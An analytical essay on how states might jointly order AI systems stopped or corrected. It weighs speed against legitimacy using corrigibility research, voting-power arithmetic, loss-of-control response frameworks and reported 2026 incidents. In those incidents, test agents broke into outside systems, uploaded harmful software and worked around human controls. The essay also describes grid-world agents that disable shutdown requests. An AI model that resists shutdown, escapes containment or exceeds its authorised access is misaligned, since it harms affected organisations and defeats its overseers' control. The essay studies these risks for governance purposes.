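# Speed and Legitimacy in International Authority to Stop or Correct AI Systems

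## Who could order an AI system stopped or changed

International authority to stop or correct an AI system means a power, shared by several states, to decide whether a particular system keeps running and whether its developers must change it. As of December 2026 no such authority exists, although researchers have proposed many institutions that might hold part of it. Any design has to produce orders in time to matter and get the states bound by those orders to accept them, and these two requirements conflict.

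Suppose a company runs an AI system in data centres in one country. The system has begun breaking into computers abroad, and card payments have stopped working in a neighbouring country. Four states, including the host and the neighbour, have signed a treaty that requires all four to agree before anyone can order the system shut down. The neighbour wants an immediate shutdown. The company has assured the host's ministers that its engineers can contain the problem, and the ministers would prefer to believe it. The third government asks for evidence, which is stored on the company's servers. The fourth cannot assemble its cabinet before morning, and by then the system may have copied itself onto machines that no signatory controls. If the treaty instead let the neighbour order the shutdown alone, the order would come within minutes. But the host would then have to shut down a system run by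 one of its most valuable companies on the word of a foreign government, perhaps a rival, and it might well refuse.

### Orders, principals and corrigibility

A stop order is an instruction to halt an AI system's operation or training, and whoever issued it can later lift it. A correction changes the system's objectives, training or permissions (which files, accounts and networks it may use). Correction in the broad sense includes stopping, and the technical distinction between them is small. Hudson (2025) points out in *Corrigibility Transformation* that one can treat a shutdown as an update to an agent's goal, and an update as shutting down one agent and replacing it with another.

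Stopping an AI system and correcting it differ more in political terms. For a multinational authority, meaning a body through which several states make such decisions jointly, a stop order is a yes-or-no decision. To order a correction, its members must also agree on what the system should do instead. Hudson gives three reasons for changing an agent's goal: the developers specified it wrongly, the agent learned something other than what they specified, or people's wishes have changed. Governments could probably settle a specification error or a training fault with engineers' help. A change in what people want is a dispute about goals, and governments would bring their existing disagreements to it.

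Both kinds of order depend on the system obeying them. An AI system's principal is the person or body whose instructions its developers build it to follow, and corrigibility is the system's disposition to let that principal stop, correct or retrain it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) defines a corrigible system as one that cooperates with its developers or users when they apply corrective interventions. Hudson's stricter definition compares the best actions for an agent with a given goal with what the best actions would be if updates sent through the designated channels left that goal unchanged. If the two sets of actions match in every situation, the goal is corrigible, because the agent has nothing to gain by avoiding an update.

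Most goals fail that test. Hudson gives the example of an agent that crosses a grid towards a target and must pass a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. By default, the agent ignores the request. If the designer penalises ignoring it, the agent detours to press a button that disables such requests, and if the designer rewards compliance, the agent goes out of its way to trigger one. Hudson offers a mathematical method for removing these incentives and has tried it in grid worlds and, through prompts alone, on language models. For the systems that companies sell, the UK's AI Security Institute told the British prime minister in a letter of 29 November that there is no known method for making a model consistently act as its developers intend (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). An AI system could therefore fail to obey a stop order that had every necessary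 vote behind it, even if the system could tell a valid order from a forged one.

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes AI systems whose single overriding objective is to keep a designated human principal able to guide, correct and control them, because an AI with even slightly wrong values of its own may resist the people trying to fix them. If the engineering works, such a system has no ethical aims to weigh against an order. In one example from the training material, a principal demands a pamphlet denying the Holocaust, and the agent refuses and supplies accurate history. Potham and Harms label the refusal a failure to show the trait they want to instil.

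The system's behavior therefore depends almost entirely on who its principal is, because nothing in its objective restrains a careless or brutal one. Potham and Harms call for certified principals, audits, legal liability and technical limits that hold whatever the principal commands, though it is unclear how such limits would fit an agent with only one objective. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, including malicious ones. It describes building agents that defer to legitimate authority but resist misuse as an unsolved problem. It also treats whose interests come first when principals disagree as a governance choice that engineering alone cannot settle. A committee of states would be a divided principal of this kind, and Potham and Harms leave systems with several principals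 to later research.

### Developer, state or international body

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* lists three kinds of organisation that might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks: a private company, a single government, or a consortium of governments. These three are also the candidates for principal, the party that could order the system stopped or changed.

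A developer can act fastest because its engineers run the machines and read the logs. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) note in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London institute Chatham House, that private companies hold most of the relevant data on what AI systems can do and how they fail. But a company has a reason not to halt its best system, since doing so gives up revenue and perhaps its lead. The philosopher Bostrom (2025) observes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that a front-runner has less room for caution when a less scrupulous competitor is close behind. Also, no one outside the company chose the people who would make the decision.

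States can compel developers to comply. Forethought argues that a government starts with far more hard power than any company on its territory, can monitor that company, and can take it over by force. A developer therefore remains the principal only for as long as its government allows. The main objection to state control is the number of people it leaves out. Bostrom calculates that a nationalised American project would exclude 95.8 per cent of the world's population from ownership and influence. Even the remaining 4.2 per cent might have little say. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, and Harry Truman, then vice-president, learned of it only after Franklin Roosevelt died. Bostrom uses these facts to argue for companies with shareholders all over the world, not for an international body, but they count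 against national control either way. *Alignment is not enough* adds that such control would be hard to reverse, because if the US government got hold of an AGI, nobody else would be likely to take it back.

In 2026, the US government acted alone to briefly cut off AI models used in other countries, and foreign users had to accept the decision. According to an October analysis in Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. In *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, Manthorpe described "a major panic" among AI thinkers abroad after Washington cut off access to one of the models, Fable.

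An international body would give those foreigners a voice. Chesterman and Hall, who both served on the UN's AI advisory body, stress in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026) that every country has a seat in the UN's talks on AI, which no club of powerful states or companies can match. They also concede that UN processes move slowly. Bostrom says the same of international organisations in general, and expects that a serious agency for AI could take years or decades to grow. But he is mostly discussing whether such a body could be set up in time and then run a competitive AI laboratory. A body that only has to order a stop has a much smaller job. Judging whether it would also be slow at that job requires evidence from bodies that make urgent decisions, such as the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

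### Why states would accept an order

Legitimacy is the right to make binding decisions. Binder and Golub (2020) judge it by two standards in *Civil Conflict and Agenda-Setting Speed in the United Nations Security Council*. Procedural legitimacy rests on fair procedures that reflect a broad range of members' interests. A football team plays on after conceding a doubtful penalty, for example, because both sides accepted the rules and the referee before kick-off. Performance legitimacy rests on doing the job. Climbers follow an unelected mountain guide because the guide has brought earlier groups home safely.

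Speed counts towards performance. Binder and Golub argue that it matters for the Security Council's legitimacy whether it takes up a deadly conflict after six days, after six months or never. By the same reasoning, even a fair decision would damage the legitimacy of the body that made it if it reached the neighbour with the failed card payments a week late. Because slowness can itself weaken a body's right to rule, speed and legitimacy are not simply opposed.

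Legitimacy can also make decisions faster. Wilkinson and colleagues studied the responses to the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic. They conclude that authority tends to concentrate temporarily in a crisis, and that certain officials or experts can bypass the usual veto points. Decisions come quickly when others recognise that authority, but responses fragment or stall when they contest it. Three cases from other fields cannot establish a rule for AI, and none required one country to switch off another's machine. The mechanism would still apply to a stop order, because the order takes effect only once every operator has carried it out.

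Member states can pool authority by exercising it together through votes, or delegate it to an official or a staff body, such as a secretariat. Delegation lets the official or staff act in an emergency without waiting for the members to meet, but it can also let them take actions that the members would never have approved.

Much of the argument about AI is about which of two risks people fear more. One is that states voting together will still be debating when it is too late to act. Bostrom expects any arrangement that relies entirely on ordinary regulation to fall behind if AI advances very fast, and compares the situation to a military campaign, which needs commanders in the field who use their own judgement. In the same passage, he raises the opposite risk, that the faster events move, the more depends on the values and competence of whoever holds the key posts. If an official could halt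 a country's leading AI system in ten minutes, others would have reason to bribe or threaten that official, or to install a friend in the post. Nobody else could examine the evidence in that time, so the other states would have to trust that the official was acting in good faith.

### The position in December 2026

*International AI Institutions*, a literature review that Maas and Villalobos published in 2023, covers forty-nine proposals for new AI bodies and sorts them into seven models. Two of the models come close to a power to stop AI systems: enforcement of standards or restrictions, and stabilisation and emergency response. The bodies that governments have set up since then have milder roles. The UN has a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which held its first session in Geneva in July 2026. National AI institutes, the government bodies that test advanced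 models, have formed a network now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It develops shared methods for measuring and evaluating AI systems, which could help states agree that a system is dangerous, but it cannot order anyone to switch that system off. Even the new international agency that Chesterman and Hall propose would be limited to evidence, common standards, incident reporting and help for regulators.

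Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the lack of anything stronger to deadlock, in which agreement never comes, rather than delay, in which it comes late. The United States can regulate its AI companies at home whenever it chooses, so it has no incentive to constrain them by treaty. China cannot accept inspections that would let outsiders see confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or training processes. Without inspections, each country would have to rely on the other's assurance that a system was off.

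The institutions between these two powers are weak. The UN generally cannot override a sovereign state on technology, and because it seeks consensus, its texts tend to include only what every member will accept. The companies have the money and expertise. When Britain founded its AI institute in 2023, it committed £100 million over two years, which Wilkinson and colleagues say is less than the big laboratories spend in a week. Governments also disagree about basic facts, including whose assessment of a risk to believe. This may be the worst obstacle to an emergency order, because it would remain even if the rivals decided to cooperate. In the payments case, the third government was waiting for evidence but had no neutral source for it.

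From this, Wilkinson and colleagues infer that rapid progress may become possible only after an AI crisis has made inaction too damaging. Because such an agreement would come too late for the crisis that prompted it, they urge governments to prepare draft treaties, shutdown protocols and conditions for emergency decisions in advance. Their March 2026 claim that the US government preferred to shield its industry from any regulation is now out of date, since three months later it forced Anthropic's models off the market. That episode still broadly fits the rest of their account, because the United States acted alone and under its own law.

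Chesterman and Hall argue that waiting for unanimity would mean paralysis, and that a coalition of willing states could start work without the two leading powers and build legitimacy over time. That seems right for standards and shared evidence. A stop order is harder, because the companies that build and host the most advanced systems are overwhelmingly in the United States and China, and a coalition without those two countries would have nobody there to enforce it.

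Britain made the most recent attempt to bring them in. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain hopes to agree during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI serves good ends. The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. This is a call for agreement, addressed to the G20, which Maas and Villalobos class as an informal coalition of states. Only the guardrail on human control is relevant to a stop order. Its aim is that "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in", but "we" could mean a company's engineers, their government or the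 G20.

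## How much time there would be to act

Stepping in takes more than a decision. Someone has to detect that an AI system is misbehaving, verify that the signs are real and trace them to a particular system, decide what to do, carry out the decision, and confirm that it worked. Voting rules affect only the deciding. An intervention succeeds if

*detect + verify + decide + carry out + confirm < time until the harm can no longer be undone*

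where each term is a length of time and the clock starts when the misbehaviour starts, which may be well before any government hears about it. Confirmation belongs in the sum because, if a shutdown has failed, someone needs time to try again.

Suppose, for illustration, that the system in the payments case would need 24 hours to copy itself out of reach. The neighbour's banks might take six hours to realise they are under attack, and engineers might take another five to trace it. If the company needs three hours to shut the system down and inspectors need two to check, the four governments have eight hours left to agree, and a cabinet that cannot meet before morning could use up all of them.

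The steps can overlap. Ministers can start talking while engineers are still tracing the source, and a provisional measure, such as cutting one data centre's outside connections, can push the deadline back. The deadline is usually a guess. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short phase in which a system that is trying to escape already acts independently but still runs on machines that people can identify. Once the system has spread to backup locations, switching off the original machines no longer ends the problem.

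### Matching the response to the emergency

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher takes this definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report and treats the costly and impossible cases separately. If regaining control is impossible, no response plan will help, so people have to prepare beforehand, for example by making sure they can always shut down power stations by hand. If it is extremely costly, people can still respond, and the right response depends on whether the loss of control is adversarial or accidental.

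Loss of control can be adversarial, when an AI system intentionally works to undermine human control, or accidental. In accidental cases, automated systems may react to one another faster than people can supervise them, or a society may come to depend on AI so heavily that it cannot agree to switch it off. Gruetzemacher recommends responding to accidents with circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs that are easy to reset, because the trouble ends once the systems no longer affect one another. Gruetzemacher recommends escalation against an adversarial system because it adapts. Officials authorise each step, with more senior officials authorising the harsher ones, and every measure stays in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone.

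The measures also depend on severity, which Gruetzemacher divides into three classes according to how much damage to infrastructure the incident justifies.

| Class | Circuit breakers (accidental) | Authorised escalation (adversarial) |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no serious restriction of infrastructure | Automatic kill switches, isolated environments, points at which a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolating the affected system, AI built to counter it |
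| 1: serious restriction | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up a national network, emergency control of computing power | Splitting up or shutting down networks, denying the system computing power, coordinated international response |
| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, cutting links across borders | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic side effects |

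Class 0 measures affect a single data centre at most, so a developer or the host state can take them alone. A state can also take most Class 1 measures alone if the system has stayed inside its borders. Gruetzemacher argues that if copies are running in several countries, no single country can contain them unless the others cooperate or it violates their sovereignty. The Class 2 circuit breakers, by definition, require several governments to act.

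But sorting measures by scale does not account for the payments case. Switching off one company's system in one data centre is a Class 0 measure, but the country that needs the shutdown has no power to order it because the data centre is in another country. Even a small technical step can therefore require an international decision.

Gruetzemacher's rule of thumb is that a class of measures becomes justified when the damage from the incident is roughly as large as the damage the measures would do. Class 2 measures are therefore very hard to justify, because a shutdown could disrupt food, water and medical supplies for billions of people. Gruetzemacher wants extremely confident verification before a shutdown, but concedes in a footnote that it may be impossible to get quickly. The most drastic decisions would therefore take the longest to verify, possibly with the least time available. Leaders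 could authorise a shutdown sooner if their country had stored food and prepared its hospitals, because they would have less to fear from the disruption.

Carrying out the decision could be slow too. Vermeer (2025), at the American research institute RAND, examined global options including an internet shutdown and AI tools that hunt other AI. According to Gruetzemacher, Vermeer found that shutting down the whole global network would be particularly difficult.

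Other work on preparedness, which Gruetzemacher also summarises, deals mostly with getting organisations ready. At RAND, Somani and colleagues (2025) emphasise readiness and coordination among the parties, while Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) concentrate on the institutions needed before anyone can plan a response. Stix and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, give more detail, with a playbook and their own classification of incidents. At the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, Whittlestone and Hobbs (2026) model the conditions under which control could fail, and Shane, Moulange and Whittlestone (2026) look for gaps in the UK government's arrangements. The 2026 framework does not discuss international coordination, which Gruetzemacher counts among its most significant limitations, so it gives no estimate of how long several governments would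 need to authorise anything in the table.

### The incidents of 2026

Real incidents give some idea of the other steps. In the summer of 2026, several organisations discovered that AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had attacked outside computers during tests of their hacking ability. The fullest accounts are Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the *Incident Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which accompanies a technical report. All three organisations had switched off some of the safeguards that protect ordinary users. Meta has disclosed similar behaviour by its models, according to Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

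| Who ran the tests | Start of the activity | Who noticed | Time until someone noticed | Time from then until the tests stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 July | Its security monitoring, 19 July | 11 days | About a day |
| Anthropic | April (earliest case) | Its own review of past tests, 23 July | About three months | Same day |
| AISI | 25 July | Its security monitoring, 28 July | About three days | Within an hour |

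OpenAI had been getting warnings for longer than the eleven days in its case suggest. In late May an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled the trouble in early July did not grasp the significance of what the agents were doing. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a particular test and, according to OpenAI's technical report, on-call staff advised against stopping it because they thought that was unnecessary. After an outage on 4 July, the company took the affected service offline and made repairs. It resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the public internet the next day. Gruetzemacher had warned in May that lifting containment before removing the threat puts everyone back where they started.

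Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They went from initial access to one part of its systems to administrator access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, shows that the company detected the intrusion and expelled the attackers without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its data, and took another three days to find evidence that the attacker was probably its own system.

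After stopping the tests, OpenAI took until 23 July to shut down the workloads that used this family of models. It halted all training and use of the model mainly responsible on 25 July, and on 29 July it shut down another version from the same family that it had missed. Although the company owned the models and had a strong incentive to find them all, confirming the shutdown took ten days from the first alert. Foreign inspectors would probably need longer.

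Anthropic's case shows how long an attack can go unnoticed. Anthropic searched 141,006 past test runs only because of OpenAI's public disclosure, and found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The two it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. In one incident, a model uploaded harmful software to a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it before the registry's automatic defences removed it after about an hour. In another, the model concluded that its target was real and stopped on its own, although it had already broken in.

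At AISI, agents misbehaved in 10 of 122 runs, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 model accounted for 17 of the 19 actions the institute catalogued. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, and the project's volunteer maintainer refused it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but admitted that harm was sometimes narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert. Nobody was watching the tests as they ran, and the institute's general security monitoring picked up the activity.

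None of these incidents was a loss of control in the strict sense, because the operators regained control with moderate effort, using what Gruetzemacher would call Class 0 measures. The incidents are also hard to classify as either accidental or adversarial. OpenAI's agents worked around human controls while trying to solve the tasks they had been given. A responder choosing between a circuit breaker and an escalation plan in the first hour might not have known which applied. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the framework does not yet explain how to tell the difference.

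### Minutes, days and months

The time available for a joint decision depends on the kind of emergency. The ranges below are estimates based on the 2026 incidents and comparisons with other fields, because nobody has yet had to deal with a full loss of control.

If automated systems set off harmful reactions in one another, there could be only seconds or minutes to act. Gruetzemacher compares this to a stock-market flash crash, in which trading programs react to one another, and notes that some kinds of loss of control could happen too fast for any human decision. No committee can vote in that time, and even a single official with full authority might not respond soon enough. Stock exchanges and nuclear reactors use automatic cut-offs for this reason. States could still jointly decide in advance when a cut-off should operate, and afterwards whether to switch the systems back on, but the stop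 itself would have to be automatic.

If an agent got loose on outside networks, there could be hours or days to act. The 13 hours at Hugging Face and the one hour on the software registry are the best published figures for how quickly such an agent can do damage, though neither marks when the harm became irreversible. A body whose members are always on call might decide within half a day, but one that keeps office hours probably could not. The Hugging Face intrusion spread over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week. Anthropic identified its three incidents on a Friday and notified the organisations concerned on the Monday.

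A training run usually allows weeks or months to act. OpenAI later found that unauthorised communication between agents had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the July attack. Inspectors with access to the run's records might have had time to ask for changes, and their governments might have had time to debate those changes.

Safety thresholds can also become too lax over a period of months, without any single event that draws attention to the change. AISI had accepted the risk of giving earlier models open internet access and admits that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as the models improved. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures such improvement by the "time horizon", the length of task (in skilled human working time) that a model completes half the time. In January METR estimated that the horizon had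 doubled about every 89 days since 2024. Its November post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months for largely software-based tasks. At the November rate, the horizon would grow roughly tenfold in a year. States that reviewed a threshold annually would end up applying it to systems very different from those they had designed it for. A tenfold longer horizon need not mean ten times the danger, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when it is scored automatically.

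Regulators already work on this scale of months. In October, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their July disclosures. It could open formal investigations in December or delay the decision until January, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission is assessing whether the companies broke the rules, which takes longer than deciding whether to switch something off, so its pace is weak evidence of how fast it could handle an emergency. But at METR's November rate, the models' time horizon would more than double between July and December.

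Changing a system's objectives because people's wishes have changed is the least urgent case, and ordinary diplomacy might be fast enough. The danger is that governments deadlock while the system keeps running on its old objectives. Gruetzemacher describes an even slower process, "slow capture", in which a society loses the skills and institutions it would need to manage without AI. This would take years, and the last good moment to act could pass without anyone noticing.

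### Detection as the bottleneck

A sceptic could conclude from these cases that voting rules hardly matter. AISI took about three days to notice its problem and an hour to stop it, while Anthropic took about three months to notice and less than a day to stop it. If detection takes eleven days and a vote takes two, abolishing the vote shortens the total by only about 15 per cent. On this view, the money would be better spent on monitoring.

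For the systems and safeguards of 2026, the sceptic is largely right. But the organisations in the table decided quickly because each controlled its own tests and could stop them without anyone else's agreement. The figures therefore cannot show how long four governments would have taken with the same evidence. Better monitoring would also make the time spent voting matter more. AISI is introducing monitoring of tests as they run, and OpenAI wants safeguards that work as fast as the agents do. If detection took one hour instead of eleven days, the same two-day vote would account for 98 per cent of the combined time.

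Detection did not always fail. On 27 June, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert, and staff traced the cause but judged that the test could continue. A different decision might not have prevented the July attack, because the agents found another way out within days after the company took the affected service offline on 5 July. Still, OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Faster detection would not have helped with the June alert, since staff had already seen it and misjudged it.

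Verification can itself cause delays. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse, and when it tried to use leading commercial AI models, their safety filters blocked its requests because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to a model running on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. A multinational authority could face worse problems if it relied on a developer's tools to investigate that developer.

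Hugging Face could also protect only its own servers. After it expelled the agents, they turned back to OpenAI's internal network and continued until 19 July. A legal power to order them stopped would have been useless to Hugging Face at first, because neither it nor OpenAI yet knew whose agents they were. The neighbouring country in the payments case would start from the same position. Its detection would not be complete until someone with access to the company's records told it which system to stop. The company controls those records, which are in the host country, and has a reason to wait.

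## How voting rules set the speed of a joint decision

Suppose the four governments in the payments case have learned which system to stop and have eight hours left to agree. They may still fail through delay, if the last approval arrives after the system has copied itself out of reach, or through deadlock, if one government keeps refusing. A duty officer who can wake a minister at night can shorten a delay but cannot resolve a deadlock. Requiring fewer votes helps with both problems, but it also makes mistaken shutdowns more likely.

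### Counting the ways to agree

In *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968, usually cited in its 1971 version), the sociologist James Coleman defined a body's power to act as the share of all possible patterns of yes and no votes that would pass a measure. The lower this share, the more easily the body deadlocks. A body with n members has 2^n possible patterns, so fifteen members can vote in 32,768 ways.

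| Votes needed, out of 15 | Patterns that pass | Power to act |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 32,767 | 99.997% |
| Eight (simple majority) | 16,384 | 50% |
| Nine, with no vetoes | 9,949 | 30.4% |
| Nine, including all five permanent members | 848 | 2.6% |
| All fifteen | 1 | 0.003% |

The economist Leech (2002), in *The use of Coleman's power indices to inform the choice of voting rule*, gives the fire alarm as an everyday example of the one-member rule, since anyone in the building may set it off. The rule with five permanent members is the UN Security Council's, in the simplified form that *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* (2026) uses. All five must vote yes, along with at least four of the other ten members, so 848 voting patterns pass. Without the vetoes, almost twelve times as many would pass. The original Council had eleven members and needed seven votes, including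 those of the same five, so 57 of 2,048 patterns passed, or 2.8 per cent. Coleman concluded that the rules had nearly immobilised that Council and that enlarging it reduced its power further.

Coleman also measured the power of each member. A permanent member's power to prevent action is total. Its power to initiate action is tiny, since only 848 of the 31,920 voting patterns that fail would pass if that member switched from no to yes. Leech recalls that John Maynard Keynes raised this point when Britain and the United States were designing the International Monetary Fund. The Americans held 33 per cent of the votes and wanted major decisions to require four-fifths of the votes, which would give them a veto. Keynes objected that the rule would limit American power to change things as much as it increased American power to stop changes. Similarly, a state that insisted on a veto over stop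 orders could protect its own AI systems, but if other states had vetoes too, it could not make them shut down theirs.

The index is weak because it treats every voting pattern as equally likely. *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (2023) argues that members' preferences in the EU's Council of Ministers are similar rather than independent, so support from some countries makes support from others more likely. Leech defends the assumption as a reflection of each member's right to vote either way, and Coleman warned against using the analysis to predict behaviour. The simple count also treats an abstention as a no, but in the Security Council a permanent member blocks a draft only by voting against it, as *Towards a Switching-Algebraic Theory of Weighted Monotone Voting Systems* (2023) explains. The figure of 2.6 per cent is therefore not the Security Council's chance of acting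 in an emergency, which only its record can help to estimate.

The ranking of the rules is more reliable than the percentages. Any set of votes that passes under one rule in the table also passes under every rule above it, so a stricter rule cannot make agreement more likely, provided governments vote the same way under both. The size of the gaps between the rules depends on how willing governments are to vote yes. If each of the fifteen governments had an independent 90 per cent chance of voting yes, a measure that needed nine votes would almost always pass. With the five vetoes it would pass 59 per cent of the time, and under unanimity 21 per cent.

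### Waiting for the capitals

Coleman's count leaves out time. To calculate a delay, suppose that all fifteen members will eventually say yes and that each capital answers independently, after 24 hours on average. Suppose also that the answering times follow an exponential distribution, so a capital that has not yet answered is equally likely to do so in the next hour however long it has already taken.

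While all fifteen are still considering, answers arrive fifteen times as fast as they would from a single capital, so the first takes 24/15 hours on average, or about an hour and a half. Fourteen capitals then remain, and the next answer takes a further 24/14 hours. The gaps grow as fewer capitals are left, and the last one takes another 24 hours by itself. Adding up the first k gaps gives the average wait for k answers out of n:

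*expected wait in hours = 24 × (H(n) − H(n − k))*

where H(n) stands for 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n, and H(0) is zero. Two yes votes take about 3 hours, nine take 21, and all fifteen take 80.

A veto slows a decision even when nobody uses it. If the nine votes must include those of five particular members, the wait rises from 21 hours to about 55. Getting all five of those votes takes 24 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) hours on average, and the other four votes have nearly always arrived by then.

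When a joint decision has a deadline, the chance of meeting it matters more than the average time taken. If the four governments in the payments case each take 24 hours on average to reply, the chance that all four reply within eight hours is below 1 per cent. If replies from any two were enough, the chance would be 32 per cent, and if any one were enough, 74 per cent. But if duty officers cut the average reply time to two hours, all four would reply within eight hours 93 per cent of the time. Faster replies can therefore improve the chance of meeting a deadline as much as a looser voting rule, without any government giving up its vote.

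Real governments decide less independently than this. They wait for their allies, their officials sleep at similar hours, and they may all need the same evidence. If the company has not released its logs, fourteen governments may all be waiting for them, and lowering the number of votes required from fifteen to nine would save little time.

### What speed costs in mistakes

Suppose five assessors examine an AI system separately. Each detects a real danger 80 per cent of the time and raises a false alarm about a safe system 5 per cent of the time. The table gives the results for each number of alarms that a treaty might require to stop the system.

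| Assessors needed | False stops, if the system is safe | Misses, if it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 22.6% | 0.03% |
| Two | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Three | 0.12% | 5.8% |
| Four | 0.003% | 26% |
| All five | 0.00003% | 67% |

If any one of the five can stop the system, a safe system keeps running only if all five stay quiet. The chance of that is 0.95^5, or 77.4 per cent. If all five must agree, they stop a dangerous system only when all five notice the danger. The chance of that is 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent, so they miss about two dangers in three.

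These figures assume that the assessors make their mistakes independently. Suppose that half the time all five rely on the same data and give the same answer, right or wrong. Under the three-of-five rule, false stops rise from 0.12 to 2.6 per cent and misses from 5.8 to 12.9 per cent. Under unanimity, false stops rise from almost zero to 2.5 per cent. *SoK* (2026), a survey of economic infrastructure for AI agents, gives a formula for the number of independent members a committee is equivalent to: n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between two members' errors. With ρ at 0.5, as here, the five assessors are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. Adding assessors would not solve the problem, because a majority in this example would still miss at least 10 per cent of dangers, however large the committee.

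Governments might well use AI models as assessors, and those models make many of the same errors. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models that were checking facts, mathematical solutions, computer code and the truth of answers. The underlying error correlation between openly available models from different families was about 0.6 (on a scale related to, but not the same as, the ρ above). Li and Hai calculate that if each judge is right 80 per cent of the time, a majority vote among an unlimited number of judges would still keep between 21 and 90 per cent of a single judge's error. Asking one model repeatedly was nearly useless, because it mostly repeated its mistakes. Five states that all questioned the same developer's model would therefore have little more than one independent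 opinion.

The figures also hold only if every assessor votes honestly. *Asymptotic Optimality in Byzantine Distributed Quickest Change Detection* (2019) analyses networks of sensors, some of which an attacker controls. The number of alarms required must exceed the number of compromised sensors, or the attacker can trigger a response alone. It must not exceed the number of honest sensors, or the attacker can block detection by keeping the compromised ones silent. With five assessors, two of them dishonest, only the three-of-five rule meets both conditions, and it would still perform badly. If the two stay silent, all three honest assessors must notice the danger, and the group misses it 49 per cent of the time. If the two always vote to stop, one mistaken stop vote from an honest assessor is enough, and false stops rise to 14 per cent.

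Even assessors who want the right outcome may not report what they see. *Tradeoffs in Hierarchical Voting Systems* (2021) notes that unanimity is often worse than majority voting on both kinds of error, although in the table it has by far the fewest false stops. Strategic voting could explain the difference. Under unanimity, an assessor's vote to stop changes the outcome only when the other four have also voted to stop. An assessor who realizes this may defer to the others' presumed judgement and vote against their own evidence. If everyone does so, the five votes contain much less information than they appear to.

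### Bargaining and hold-outs

Assessors only judge whether a danger exists, but governments also have interests, and one whose consent is essential can ask for something in return. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), Buchanan and Tullock ask which voting rule a rational person would choose before knowing which side of future votes they will be on. That person weighs two costs. The external cost is the harm from decisions that others take against one's wishes. It is highest when any single member can act for the group, and it falls to zero under unanimity, because any member can block a harmful decision. The decision cost is the time and effort of reaching agreement, which rises with the number of people who must agree, and very steeply near unanimity. The best rule is the one with the lowest total cost.

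On this reasoning, a simple majority has no special merit, and the same group should use different rules for different decisions. Buchanan and Tullock expect people to demand near-unanimity when the group could confiscate their property, and to accept looser rules for ordinary public business. A host state would probably see a foreign order to shut down its best AI system as closer to confiscation, while a neighbouring state might see it as more like a fire regulation.

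Another chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, explains why agreement takes so much time and effort near unanimity. Under majority rule, the others can replace a member who demands too much with someone more reasonable, but unanimity requires everyone's consent, so members can gain by holding out. If speed were all that mattered, the best arrangement would be to let one person decide for everyone, which Buchanan and Tullock call dictatorship.

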